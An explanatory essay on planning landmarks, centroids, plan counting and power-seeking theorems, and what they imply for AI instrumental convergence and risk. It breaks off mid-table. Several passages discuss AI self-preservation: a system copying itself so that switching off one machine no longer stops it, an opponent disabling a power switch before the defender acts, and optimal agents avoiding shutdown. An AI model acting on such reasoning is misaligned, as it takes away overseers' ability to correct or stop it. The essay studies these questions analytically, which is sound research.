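Pozanco and colleagues' algorithm chooses such early moves by weighting the landmarks of the separate goals. On a small map of the police task, each of the three stations has one cell that matters only to that escape. Three cells in the middle of the map matter to both the bus and the train, so each of them appears twice in the list. The list therefore has nine entries, 3 + (3 × 2), for six different cells. The weight of a cell is the number of times it appears divided by the length of the list:

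- each station cell has a weight of 1/9, or 0.11;
- each middle cell has a weight of 2/9, or 0.22.

Measured as a share of goals, the station cells would score 1/3 and the middle cells 2/3, the same two-to-one ratio. Every cell is free at the start, so by the basic definition all six "this cell is free" facts would be trivial landmarks for all three escapes. The weights are informative only because the algorithm counts a fact for the goals whose plans need it.

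The patrol then moves towards a centroid, a reachable state with the lowest weighted average cost to a set of goals. For *n* goals with weights *w*ᵢ, the algorithm minimises

(1/*n*) × Σ *w*ᵢ × (cost of the cheapest plan from the state to goal *i*)

Here the "goals" are the patrol's possible targets, the six cells it might have to block. The patrol takes one step towards the middle while the terrorist takes one step north. The terrorist's step makes the plane unlikely, and the bus and the train share the middle cells, so the patrol can block the route with one more move. If the patrol had stayed still at first, no counterplan would have existed.

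Moving early is risky. If the terrorist had been heading for the airport, the patrol would have done better to stay near it. Pozanco and colleagues acknowledge that in some tasks, moving to the centroid prevents the defender from stopping an opponent it could otherwise have stopped.

### Centroids and keeping options open

*Finding Centroids and Minimum Covering States in Planning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2019) introduced centroids with the example of a forest ranger choosing where to camp before knowing where a fire will break out. A centroid minimises the average distance to the possible fires, while a minimum covering state minimises the distance to the farthest one. On 20 random maps with four possible fires each, centroids had an average distance of 8.0 and a maximum of 11.8, compared with an average of 8.5 and a maximum of 10.6 for minimum covering states. Finding them exactly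 took nearly nine minutes per map. Later work has made the computation much faster, most recently *Computing Planning Centroids and Minimum Covering States Using Symbolic Bidirectional Search* (Pozanco, Torralba and Borrajo, 2024).

Moving to a centroid resembles keeping one's options open, since the agent prepares for several goals before committing to one. At the start of the robot task, each far job is five actions away and the lamp is one, so the average distance to the four goals, weighted equally, is four. From the corridor, with the door unlocked, each goal is two actions away, which gives the lowest average of any state in which the robot has not yet done any of the jobs. The corridor is not a landmark for the lamp, and going there delays lighting it, but a robot that expected to receive one of the four goals at random would do well to wait there. Averages can therefore be used to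 identify steps that help with many goals even though some of those goals do not require them, which is closer to Bostrom's wording than a shared landmark is.

However, the average only includes goals on a list, so other things the robot could do from a state don't affect that state's average. And if the goals are compatible, the true centroid is a state in which the agent has already achieved all of them. The robot could do all four jobs in advance and be at distance zero from every goal. This would prepare it for any of the goals, but would hardly keep its options open. A formal measure of power in the AI safety literature also averages over goals, but uses randomly drawn goals instead of a short list.

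A defender who can prepare the environment can also gain time by making an agent reveal its goal earlier. Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, do this by removing actions. In one example, a robot starts at the bottom of a grid, midway between goals in the two upper corners, and can move up four times without revealing which corner is its goal. Removing the first upward move forces it to move left or right immediately.

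Removing actions can also create landmarks, because it removes plans and never adds any. Existing landmarks remain landmarks, and a step that was optional may become unavoidable. In the version of the robot task with a ladder, sealing the window would make holding the key a landmark for the far goals again.

### The experiment

Pozanco and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 random tasks in each of four domains. The police domain uses 10 × 10 grid maps with three possible escapes. In the second domain, a robot arm builds one of five words from lettered blocks while the defender tries to paint the top of a block, which stops the arm from moving it. In the third, a Martian steals samples from a rover or interrupts its communications. In the fourth, a company tries to hire one of five graduates while a rival books the same interview slots.

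Until a counterplan became available, the defender either stood still, moved towards the centroid, acted at random, or moved towards one randomly chosen target. The table shows the proportion of tasks in which the defender stopped the opponent with each of these behaviours.

| Domain | Standing still | Centroid | Random actions | Random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
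| Painted blocks | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Rovers and Martians | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Hiring | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Averaged over the four domains, moving towards the centroid raised the success rate from 50% to about 73%. Moving towards a random target raised it to about 63%, so roughly half of the gain came from simply moving towards a plausible target. The centroid helped most with the painted blocks. Its advantage with the Martians is uncertain because, with 100 tasks, each rate has a sampling error of four or five percentage points. A Martian can also reach any location in one action, so its starting position matters little.

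Anticipation added little computing time, at most about nine seconds on average in any domain. In the police domain, the anticipating defender's successful counterplans averaged 7.2 actions, compared with 2.4 for a defender who stood still. Pozanco and colleagues attribute the difference partly to harder tasks that only the anticipating defender could solve.

### What the defender has to know

These results depend on several assumptions. The defender knows every action available to the opponent and what each one does. The opponent's real goal is on the defender's list, and the defender sees everything the opponent does. The opponent follows an optimal or nearly optimal plan and changes neither the plan nor the goal during the episode. Pozanco and colleagues defend the first two assumptions as realistic for police work, computer security and strategy games, and leave deceptive opponents to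 future work.

Most of these assumptions would be doubtful for people trying to stop an advanced AI system. No list of actions is complete for a system that learns or invents new methods, and one unlisted action can eliminate a landmark, as the ladder did. Nobody writes down the goals that a network acquires in training, so the real one may be missing from the list of possible goals. Observers may record a system's outputs without understanding what they are for, and software can take many actions in the time a person needs for one.

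A defender has less need to know the opponent's goal when many possible goals share a landmark. If a system has to be running to achieve anything, switching it off blocks every unfinished goal, including goals nobody thought to list. But this works only if the system depends on that particular machine. If it can copy itself to another computer, "this machine is on" is no longer a landmark, as with the two identical keys. The landmark is then "at least one copy is running", and the defender would have to stop every copy, which may take far more actions.

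The assumption of a fixed plan matters most for self-preservation. In the experiment, the opponent carries out a plan computed in advance and ignores the defender. An opponent that took the defender into account could use the same calculation to work out which facts it needs to stay true until its last step and how quickly the defender could make each one false. It could then protect the most vulnerable facts first. The robot with the guard, for example, would deal with the power switch before going for the key.

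## How many plans pass through a given step

The test for a landmark gives the same answer for a step that 99% of plans contain and a step that only 1% contain, since neither is in every plan. Counting plans separates the two. Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025), in *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, illustrate this with a researcher who is asleep and has to give a talk at AAAI, an AI conference. The task has two plans:

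- wake up, go to the conference, give the talk;
- wake up, get ready, go to the conference, give the talk.

The researcher can also go on sleeping, but neither plan includes that action.

### Plan shares and facets

Speck and colleagues count only plans up to a chosen length ℓ. They call an action "brave" if at least one of these plans contains it and "cautious" if all of them do. With ℓ = 4, the cautious actions are waking up, going to the conference and giving the talk. Getting ready is brave but not cautious, and sleeping is neither.

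A cautious action is like a landmark, except that a landmark has to occur in every plan, whatever its length. On the road map from A to D, a traveller who may make at most two moves has to go through E. If three moves are allowed, the traveller can go through B and C instead. A tight limit on plan length can therefore make a step look unavoidable when it is only part of the shortest route.

The plan share of an action lies between these extremes:

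share(*a*) = (number of plans up to length ℓ that contain *a*) / (number of plans up to length ℓ)

In the example, waking up has a share of 1, getting ready 1/2 and sleeping 0. If the task has no plan, Speck and colleagues set the share to 0.

Facts and combinations of steps also have shares. On the road map with a limit of three moves, "at C" and "at E" each have a share of 1/2, while "at C or at E" has a share of 1. A disjunctive landmark is thus a combination with a share of 1, though each of its parts may have a much smaller share.

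Speck and colleagues call an action a facet if some plans contain it and others don't. A facet's significance is the proportion of facets that are no longer open choices once the planner commits to it. Suppose a traveller can cross a river by tunnel, by ferry and then bus, or by ferry and then taxi. All four means of transport are facets. Committing to the tunnel leaves nothing to decide, so its significance is 1. The ferry's significance is 1/2, because two of the four facets, the bus and the taxi, remain open. Yet the ferry has the larger plan share, 2/3 against 1/3, so a step that many plans contain may settle little about the rest of the plan.

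### The cost of counting

The limit on plan length makes some of these questions easier than the general landmark test, which is PSPACE-complete. Speck and colleagues let the limit grow only polynomially with the size of the task, so a program can write out any plan within the limit and check it quickly.

| Question about plans up to the limit | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does some plan contain the action? | NP-complete |
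| Does every plan contain the action? | coNP-complete |
| Is the action a facet? | NP-complete |
| How many plans are there? | #P-complete |
| Is the action's share exactly *p*? | C₌P-complete |

Whether some plan contains a given action is an NP problem, so a short piece of evidence can confirm a "yes", in this case one plan with the action. Whether every plan contains it is a coNP problem, so short evidence can confirm a "no", in this case one plan without the action. Together, these two plans prove that the action is a facet. No such short evidence is known for a count. #P is the class of problems of counting how many pieces of evidence exist, and C₌P covers exact comparisons between such counts. Finding the share of plans that contain the action takes two counts, one of all the plans and one of those with the action.

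Speck and colleagues' tool, Planalyst, first turns the task into a logical formula. The formula has a true-or-false variable for each fact and each action at each step. Its clauses fix the initial state and the goal, allow at most one action per step, and make the facts change according to the actions. Every assignment of values that makes the formula true describes a plan.

One more clause pushes unused steps to the end. Without it, the researcher's three-action plan would fit into four steps in four different ways, depending on which step was left unused. The program would count that plan four times, so getting ready would appear in 1/5 of the plans counted instead of 1/2.

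Planalyst then rewrites the formula in a form called d-DNNF, in which alternatives never overlap and the parts of a conjunction share no variables. It can then count plans by adding the counts for alternatives and multiplying the counts for parts. The rewriting is slow, but once it is done, the tool can answer each further question quickly. It can also draw plans at random with equal probability, which is useful because the plans an ordinary planner finds may not be typical.

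The experiments used 1,094 competition tasks, with 30 minutes and 6 GiB of memory for each. Speck and colleagues multiplied the best known upper bound on each task's plan length by a factor from 1 to 1.5. The two comparison planners, K\* and SymK, count plans by generating them one at a time. The table shows how many tasks each program finished.

| Length limit | K\* | SymK | Planalyst |
|---|---|---|---|
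| 1.0 × bound | 351 | 309 | 335 |
| 1.1 × bound | 289 | 231 | 300 |
| 1.5 × bound | 112 | 91 | 170 |

Planalyst overtakes K\* as soon as the limit loosens, because the number of plans grows very quickly. The median count was above 100 plans at the tightest limit and above a million at the loosest, where the largest count exceeded 10²¹. Planalyst finished only 16% of the tasks at the loosest limit, even though the tasks are small and fully specified. Nobody will be able to count the plans for an open-ended goal in the real world, so claims about what most of those plans contain need a different argument to support them.

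### The choice of weights

A step's share also depends on how the plans are weighted. The definition above weights every plan within the limit equally. One alternative is to give a plan of length *n* a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra action halves the weight. The researcher's plans then have weights of 1/8 and 1/16, and getting ready has a share of (1/16) / (1/8 + 1/16) = 1/3.

| Action | At most three actions | At most four, equal weights | At most four, weight 2⁻ⁿ |
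|---|---|---|---|
| Wake up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Get ready | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The researcher and the conference are the same in every column. If the weights of the successful plans add up to 1, a step's share is the total weight of the plans that contain it. This total is always 1 for a landmark, but for a facet it can be any number from 0 to 1, because the weight can be divided in any way between plans that contain the step and plans that lack it. The task alone determines a step's share only when every successful plan contains the step or none does.

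Weighting all plans equally gives odd results when plans have room for unnecessary actions. In the robot task, lighting the lamp takes a single action, and the key doesn't help. With a limit of two actions, there are five plans: light the lamp; light it twice; light it, then switch it off; light it, then take the key; take the key, then light it. Taking the key appears in two of the five, a share of 2/5. With a limit of three actions, it appears in ten of 15 plans, so its share rises to 2/3.

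Speck and colleagues count such padded plans deliberately. They turned off a feature of the rival planners that removes irrelevant actions, because it discards valid plans. This is the right choice for counting plans, but it means that a step can appear in a high share of plans without being useful. Dropping the length limit doesn't remove the need to choose weights. If a robot can walk back and forth indefinitely, it has infinitely many plans, and equal weights for all of them can't add up to 1.

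### Is the danger in the space of plans?

The weighting of plans is central to a dispute about AI risk. Zack M. Davis, in a group discussion, called instrumental convergence "a fact about reality (about the space of possible plans), not AI psychology". On this view, an AI system's internals matter little, because most ways of achieving something very difficult are dangerous.

Rob Bensinger gave a fuller version of this argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, published in 2023 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. He imagines drawing a random plan from all the plans that could be written in a formal language, weighted by length. We know only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain. Bensinger holds that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone,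 for three reasons. Success usually requires knowledge and technology sufficient for many other dangerous things. A plan is more likely to work if it also gathers resources and removes threats. People are both a resource and a threat, since their bodies and food contain usable matter and they might build a rival AI.

Alexander Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on where instrumental convergence comes from, replies in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026) that this argument substitutes one claim for another. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most *goals* give an AI reason to take similar actions, such as seeking power. Success-conditioned convergence, his term, is the claim that most *plans* that achieve some hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. In the robot task, the first claim is about the share of goals that give the robot reason to take a step, and the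 second is about the share of plans that include it.

Turner then argues that both claims depend on "AI psychology", which covers anything that affects how an AI computes its next action. The claim about plans depends on it because, as in the table above, "most" has no meaning without a way to weight the plans. Bensinger weights them by length, for example, while an AI that was averse to lying would weight them differently.

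Turner compares an AI that picks whichever plan is most likely to succeed with one that does the same but considers only safe plans. The second AI will succeed less often if the best plan is unsafe, and Turner calls the difference in their chances of success the alignment tax. The world determines how large the tax is, but it affects only an AI that limits itself to safe plans.

A small calculation shows how much each side contributes. Suppose that plans containing some dangerous step succeed 90% of the time, and plans without it 30% of the time. Drawing plans at random and keeping only those that succeed changes the odds that a plan contains the step:

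odds among successful plans = odds among all candidate plans × (success rate with the step / success rate without it)

In this example, plans with the step succeed three times as often as plans without it. If half of the candidate plans contain the step, the odds that a plan contains it go from 1:1 among the candidates to 3:1 among the successful plans, so 75% of the successful plans contain it. If only one candidate in a hundred contains the step, the odds go from 1:99 to 3:99, and about 3% of the successful plans contain it. The ratio of success rates is a fact about the world, as Davis and Bensinger say, but the starting odds depend on how the candidates arise.

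An AI that maximises its chance of success chooses the plan most likely to succeed rather than a random one, so it might take the step every time even if few candidate plans included it. It might also never take the step, if the best plan happened to be a safe one that left it out, even if nearly all the others were dangerous. An AI that rejected every plan with the step would never take it either, but its success rate would be 30% instead of 90%.

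If the step is a landmark, these differences disappear. The success rate without it is zero, so every successful plan contains it, whatever the starting odds and however the AI chooses. Turner concedes that if a task can't be done in an aligned way, such as torturing everyone forever, the danger lies in trying to succeed at all. But Turner adds that neither Davis nor Bensinger claims to be describing such a case, and Bensinger says the danger applies to "the vast majority" of successful plans. Some successful plans are therefore safe, so the dangerous behaviour isn't a landmark, and the share of successful plans that contain it depends on an assumption about how an AI chooses.

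Even if a step is a landmark for a goal, we can't infer from that whether an agent will attempt the goal. Turner's own illustration is a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. A person with only a few minutes there can't eat both. Going through the door to the apples is a landmark for eating an apple, however the person thinks. But they might prefer a banana, or stay in the hallway.

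### Counting as a first explanation

In the strongest reply under Turner's post, a commenter accepts that the choice of plan matters in principle, but denies that this settles much. The commenter compares the situation to two equal containers of gas, joined by an opening with a sliding door. Anyone who closes the door will not trap more than 55% of the particles on one side. The natural explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. With 10,000 particles, the chance of such an arrangement is already below one in 10²². A device that tracks the particles and moves the door at the right instants could in principle beat these odds, but that doesn't make the explanation a bad one.

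The commenter argued that, in the same way, the claim that most programs capable of producing a brain-uploading device would kill humanity might be a good first explanation of a disaster. The commenter took no firm position on whether it is, but said Turner needs a better argument than the mere possibility of an AI that favours safe plans. Turner answered that it is still false to blame the space of programs itself and "not … the way we generate distributions over those programs", and that psychology matters more for some tasks than for others, depending on the alignment tax. The commenter replied that people talk about the gas in the same way, assuming an equal weighting, and that neither side had yet shown whether AI is like the gas.

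Equal weights work for gas because a person closing a door has no information about where the particles are, so the timing is unrelated to their arrangement. The corresponding condition for AI would be that the process that produces a plan is unrelated to whether the plan is safe. Developers try to prevent this by training systems to avoid harmful actions, but it is unclear how well such training works on tasks far harder than any in the training data.

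Bensinger goes on to claim that machine learning, as developers now practise it, will produce systems whose plans resemble random draws more than they resemble the work of a civilisation of brilliant humans. Bensinger thinks training on human writing doesn't change this, because a system can model people without being like them, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud. If the claim is right, the length-weighted draw is a reasonable approximation and the argument holds. But the claim is about how training shapes an AI's choices, and Turner says the argument needs an assumption of that kind.

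Turner also offers a weaker conjecture that someone might defend, which is that optimising hard for success produces, by default, systems that select dangerous plans, largely because unsafe plans are so common. A plausible mechanism is that training strengthens whatever tendencies complete more tasks. If dangerous steps help, then the facts about which plans work (Davis's "reality") will also influence how the system chooses (Turner's "psychology"). The strength of this influence depends on what else the training rewards or penalises, which we can't learn from counting plans.

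One commenter objected to the word "psychology" because Turner describes a prior over policies, meaning a probability for each rule of behaviour an AI might follow. A rule that never leads to an unsafe action gets a higher or lower probability, and we don't have to describe the computation behind it. This is a fair description of the argument about plans. It also means that we could learn what an AI tends to do from these probabilities without learning whether it plans.

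### Robust bottlenecks

Agents that don't know which plan will work have an extra reason to prefer steps that many plans share. *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (Wentworth, 2022) recommends that researchers who have no known series of steps to follow work on "robust bottlenecks", subproblems that stand in the way of many different plans. A pupil who wants to become a doctor can follow known steps: finish school, study, go to medical school, complete a residency. Someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 had no such list, because nobody had built one and the existing theories didn't work.

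For the amplifier, Wentworth would have made sure he could build prototypes quickly, even from odd materials, and would have looked for ways to make electric fields, charge densities and conductivity visible. After a strange result, he would first have tried to find out which variables had to be controlled to reproduce it. This work might have drawn attention to high-purity silicon, the small amounts of other elements added to it, and the surfaces between different materials. All of these turned out to matter, but a researcher could have started the work without knowing that.

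A reader's comment under the essay, which received the reply "Yup, that's right," restates the idea in terms of landmarks. The planner makes many predictive models and a plan for each, breaks the plans into landmarks, and looks for places where the landmarks cluster. The densest clusters are the robust bottlenecks.

On this reading, the weights express what the planner believes about the world. Suppose a researcher in 1940 gave a 50% chance to the theory that impurities were the main obstacle, 30% to surface effects, and 20% to something else. If purer material is necessary only under the first theory, it scores 50%. If a way to map conductivity is necessary under the first two, it scores 80% and is better to work on, even though it may not be a landmark in the actual world. The clusters are also looser than single landmarks, because different theories might require different instruments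 and "some way to map conductivity" covers all of them, much as a disjunctive landmark would.

Wentworth reports that understanding abstraction remained a bottleneck of this kind after a change of goal. Wentworth had planned to align AI by aiming systems at human values, but later corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, seemed a better target. The research priorities hardly changed, because understanding abstraction still seemed necessary for either target. Wentworth also expects people with different agendas to converge on a robust bottleneck over time, and says that two other alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, did so within about a year. This is weak evidence, since people in a small field read one another's work and might converge on a fashionable problem as easily as on a necessary one.

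An agent that followed Wentworth's advice would seek out steps because many plans share them. A high share would therefore predict that agent's behaviour, but only because we have assumed it plans this way. This is a problem for the same reader's proposal to apply the method to corrigibility. Under that proposal, an AI would keep generating models of what people want, plan how to satisfy each one, and pursue the landmarks that cluster across all of them. If Bostrom is right, the densest clusters would include acquiring resources and staying in operation, since those help with almost any version of what people want. The AI would then be pursuing the instrumental goals that corrigibility is supposed to keep in check.

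## What the power-seeking theorems prove about agents with random goals

The share of plans that contain a given step depends on the weight given to each plan. The power-seeking theorems put weights on goals instead. They describe which actions an agent is most likely to take if its goal is random and it pursues that goal well. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known of these theorems. The most likely actions keep the agent running and leave it more options, as Bostrom and Omohundro predicted, but they need not be landmarks.

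### Rewards instead of goals

The theorems use Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward. A Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects that number at each step it spends there. A policy chooses an action for each state. The process never ends, so a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient, and at γ = 1 only its long-run average reward matters.

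Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with a small graph. From the start, the agent can switch itself off or enter a room on the left or right, and it can never go back. The state "off" leads only to itself. Each room has an entrance that leads to two states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either state, R1 or R2, or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in L1, but from L2 it has to return to L1.

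They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

The average is over random reward functions *R*, and *V*\* is the total that an optimal policy collects from *s* onwards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't control already being in *s*. The factor in front turns the total into a rate per step, which keeps the number finite as γ approaches 1.

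Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that is off collects one reward forever, with an expected value of 1/2. In R1, the agent can collect the larger of two rewards forever, with an expected value of 2/3. The expected value for L1 is between these two, because an agent that prefers L2 can only be there every other step.

| State | POWER | At γ = 0.5 | As γ approaches 1 |
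|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L1 | (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ) | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| R1 or R2 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If the only reward were for being off, "off" would have the most POWER of any state.

POWER also differs from the probability that an action is optimal, which is the chance that a random reward function has an optimal policy that takes the action. In another example from the paper, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, the expected maximum of three rewards, and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first action is optimal with a probability of 1/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions. So it is not true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER.

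### The permutation argument

Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its rearrangements, which lets them prove something about most reward functions without choosing a distribution. If any reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, then swapping the reward of each left-hand state with that of its counterpart on the right makes going right strictly better. This is because the agent can do everything on the right that it can do on the left, and more.

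For example, suppose the reward is 6 in L1, 10 in L2 and 0 in every other state. A patient agent goes left and alternates between L1 and L2, for an average reward of 8. After the swap, the rewards of 6 and 10 are in the right-hand room, and the agent can stay in the state with the reward of 10.

Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so among all the ways of assigning a fixed set of reward values to the states, at least as many favour going right as going left. In the theorems, "most" refers to this count of rearrangements. Turner and colleagues point out that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice.

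The main theorem applies this reasoning to patient agents. It compares long-run patterns, meaning the fraction of time an agent eventually spends in each state. Suppose the agent can reach two sets of patterns, the first set contains a relabelled copy of the second, and neither set shares states with the remaining useful patterns. Then, for most reward functions, the best pattern is at least as likely to be in the first set as in the second.

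A corollary covers shutdown. If an agent can stay in one state forever, and could instead stay in at least one other, then most reward functions make it at least as good to end up somewhere other than the first state. The agent might still pass through that state on the way, but it can't pass through shutdown, so ending up elsewhere means never shutting down. Similarly, in the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most are nothing like the game's own score.

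### Most goals without a shared landmark

A calculation shows how this differs from a shared landmark. Remove L2 from the graph, so that there are four states in which a patient agent can remain: off, L1, R1 and R2. Let their rewards be independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is best with probability 1/4, and staying on is best with probability 3/4. (With L2 restored and uniform rewards, alternating between L1 and L2 is sometimes best, which lowers the figure for shutdown to about 23.5%.)

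Suppose that being in each of the four states is a separate planning goal. The right-hand entrance is a landmark for R1 and R2, the left-hand entrance is a landmark for L1, and neither is a landmark for "off". Three of the four goals require staying on, but no state beyond the start is a landmark for all three, so they share no step that keeps the agent on.

The disjunctive landmark "at the left-hand or the right-hand entrance" gives the same number, since it is a landmark for three of the four goals, a share of 3/4. The numbers match because each goal amounts to ending in one particular state, and the first move irreversibly determines which of these states the agent can reach. In that special case, the probability that a first move is best equals the weighted share of goals that require it.

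Outside that case, the two ideas differ. No plan for the goal can avoid a landmark, whereas the theorem describes a tendency across reward functions, so any particular agent may still prefer to be off.

The theorem is also about optimal policies, while landmarks depend on what counts as success, which someone has to define separately from the reward function. Suppose the reward is 0.9 in R1, 0.8 in L1 and 0.1 in every other state. A patient agent's best policy is to go right. But if success means a long-run average reward of at least 0.7, the agent can succeed in either room, so neither entrance is a landmark. If the threshold is raised to 0.85, the agent can succeed only in the right-hand room, so the entrance to that room becomes a landmark.

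Finally, the theorem needs a distribution over goals, or at least a count that weights all rearrangements equally, whereas identifying a shared landmark takes only a list of goals. Removing even an unlikely goal from that list can create a shared landmark.

In their review of related work, Turner and colleagues cite something closer to landmarks. Menache and colleagues (2002) designed a learning method that finds "convergently instrumental bottleneck states" and heads for them. The right-hand entrance is such a state for an agent that might want R1 or R2. But the theorems compare how many options lie beyond each choice and don't identify bottlenecks. The routes to two large sets of options may have no state in common.

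### Agents that are not optimal

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. The paper treats a decision procedure as a function with an adjustable parameter, such as a utility function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the parameter turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second.

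A simplified version of Pac-Man can end with a cherry, an apple or death by a ghost. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them and a fruit in four. Swapping death's utility with that of either fruit turns an assignment that favours death into one that favours survival, so each assignment that favours death has two counterparts. In general, suppose that *n* ways of rearranging utilities each turn every assignment that favours a set of outcomes A into one that favours another set B. If they never produce the same assignment twice, at least *n* times as many assignments favour B as favour A.

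Some very crude procedures qualify, such as picking an outcome at random, or taking a number from 1 to 6 and choosing death only if the number is 1. A procedure that always chooses death does not qualify, because no setting changes its choice.

Turner and Tadepalli then consider Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a player explores rooms and collects items. Suppose a training algorithm rewards the agent for the items it holds at the end. If the agent can find a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away, it will stay in the first room when the key is worth more, and swapping the two values will make it leave. This works only if the algorithm explores well enough to find the sword. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, so no choice of item values can make its agents leave. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores far more of the game. Turner and Tadepalli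 speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable and therefore produce agents with stronger tendencies to seek power.

The result depends as much on what the parameter describes as on the procedure. Suppose the player will die unless its first action is to climb down a ladder, and four other actions are available. If the agent values outcomes, most settings of the parameter make it climb down, because it can reach more outcomes if it survives. If it values first actions for their own sake, four times as many settings favour one of the other actions as favour climbing down, so most settings lead to its death, even though climbing down is a landmark for every outcome except an early death.

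Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes both sets of theorems. In it, Turner predicts that most objectives "would incentivize a highly intelligent AI to take over the world", but the theorems do not establish this. Turner and Tadepalli list cases in which their results do not apply or are no cause for concern: the AI shares human interests, its decisions are not retargetable, or they are retargetable only over actions. In a later post on AI psychology, Turner puts more weight on how an AI acquires its goals.

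### A model of resources

Resources play little part in the power-seeking theorems, but *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models them directly. Its model divides the universe into regions. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region, and its actions in one region can use up or produce resources that it can use in another. Suppose the agent is indifferent to some region, can gather resources there without reducing its total stock, and could use them to get a better result elsewhere. Then every optimal strategy includes a resource-producing action in that region. The same is true if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there. In a toy version, regions consist of bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1 in the regions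 it cares about. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses a unit. If it is indifferent to one region and there are enough zeros elsewhere, it burns every bit in that region except perhaps one.

In planning terms, "take something from this region" is a disjunctive optimal landmark, since every best strategy includes at least one such action. It is not a landmark, because the agent could leave the region alone and accept a worse result. The theorem also assumes that more resources would improve the agent's best result, which is the hardest part to establish for a real agent. It fails for the robot with one box to fetch, which gained nothing from the trolley. Where the assumption holds, the conclusion covers every optimal strategy, with no need to count goals.

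### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that these earlier theorems assume too much about the agent's goals or its environment. Tarsney instead uses decision trees, in which some branches depend on the agent's choice and others on chance, and every path ends in one of a finite set of outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random in a sense that requires only three things:

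- swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely utility function;
- every region of possible utility functions has some probability;
- the probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero.

A ranking of branches is weakly convergent if, for every distribution that meets these conditions, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two branches as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked branch, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that branch with probability 1.

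Tarsney then ranks branches by power in four ways and proves how strong the convergence is for each.

| Branch A gives more power than branch B if | Convergence |
|---|---|
| A offers all of B's lotteries and others besides | strict |
| all of B's lotteries lie in the interior of the set that A offers, so A allows a change in any direction | absolute |
| A offers all of B's lotteries and others besides, once some outcomes have traded places | weak |
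| B's lotteries lie in the interior of A's set, once some outcomes have traded places | strict |

Survival fits the first definition if an agent that survives can always bring about the same results as its destruction by doing nothing. Free information fits a weaker version of that definition, because an agent can ignore what it learns and so never loses an option by learning. Tarsney admits that few real choices satisfy the first two definitions, since most actions close off some options.

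### Landmarks against the three strengths

A landmark can meet the strict standard. Suppose the robot with four possible jobs will do exactly one of them and is certain to succeed, but must first decide whether to keep the key or drop it down a drain. It can do any of the four jobs with the key, but only the lamp job without it. Let the jobs' utilities be independent draws from the same continuous distribution. The robot strictly prefers to keep the key whenever one of the three far jobs is best. This happens with probability 3/4, which is the key's share as a landmark. If the lamp job is best instead, the robot is indifferent and keeps the key half the time, so overall it keeps the key with probability 7/8.

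A landmark for every job still does not meet the absolute standard. Suppose the lamp is broken, so that only the three far jobs remain, all of which require the key. The fourth outcome is now that no job gets done, which is the only outcome possible without the key. A random utility function ranks this outcome highest as often as any other, so the robot still keeps the key with probability 7/8.

Some landmarks do not meet even the weak standard. If crossing a one-way bridge is necessary for one outcome but makes three others unreachable, an agent with a random goal crosses with probability 1/4.

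Conversely, a step can be absolutely convergent without being a landmark. Suppose there are three outcomes. With one key, the robot gets the outcome it tries for 50% of the time and each of the others 25% of the time. A free spare key changes these figures to 75% and 12.5%. Any robot that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes will take the spare, yet it could have reached each outcome without it. Adding probabilities to the planning task could not make the spare a landmark, but taking it is absolutely convergent under Tarsney's definitions.

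### No complete ranking

No ranking of power can cover every choice and still predict what a random agent will do. Tarsney proves this with an agent that faces two branches. For example, with four possible outcomes, the agent can rule out one in the first branch, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second branch, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

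| Agent's utilities | Rule one out | Raise one |
|---|---|---|
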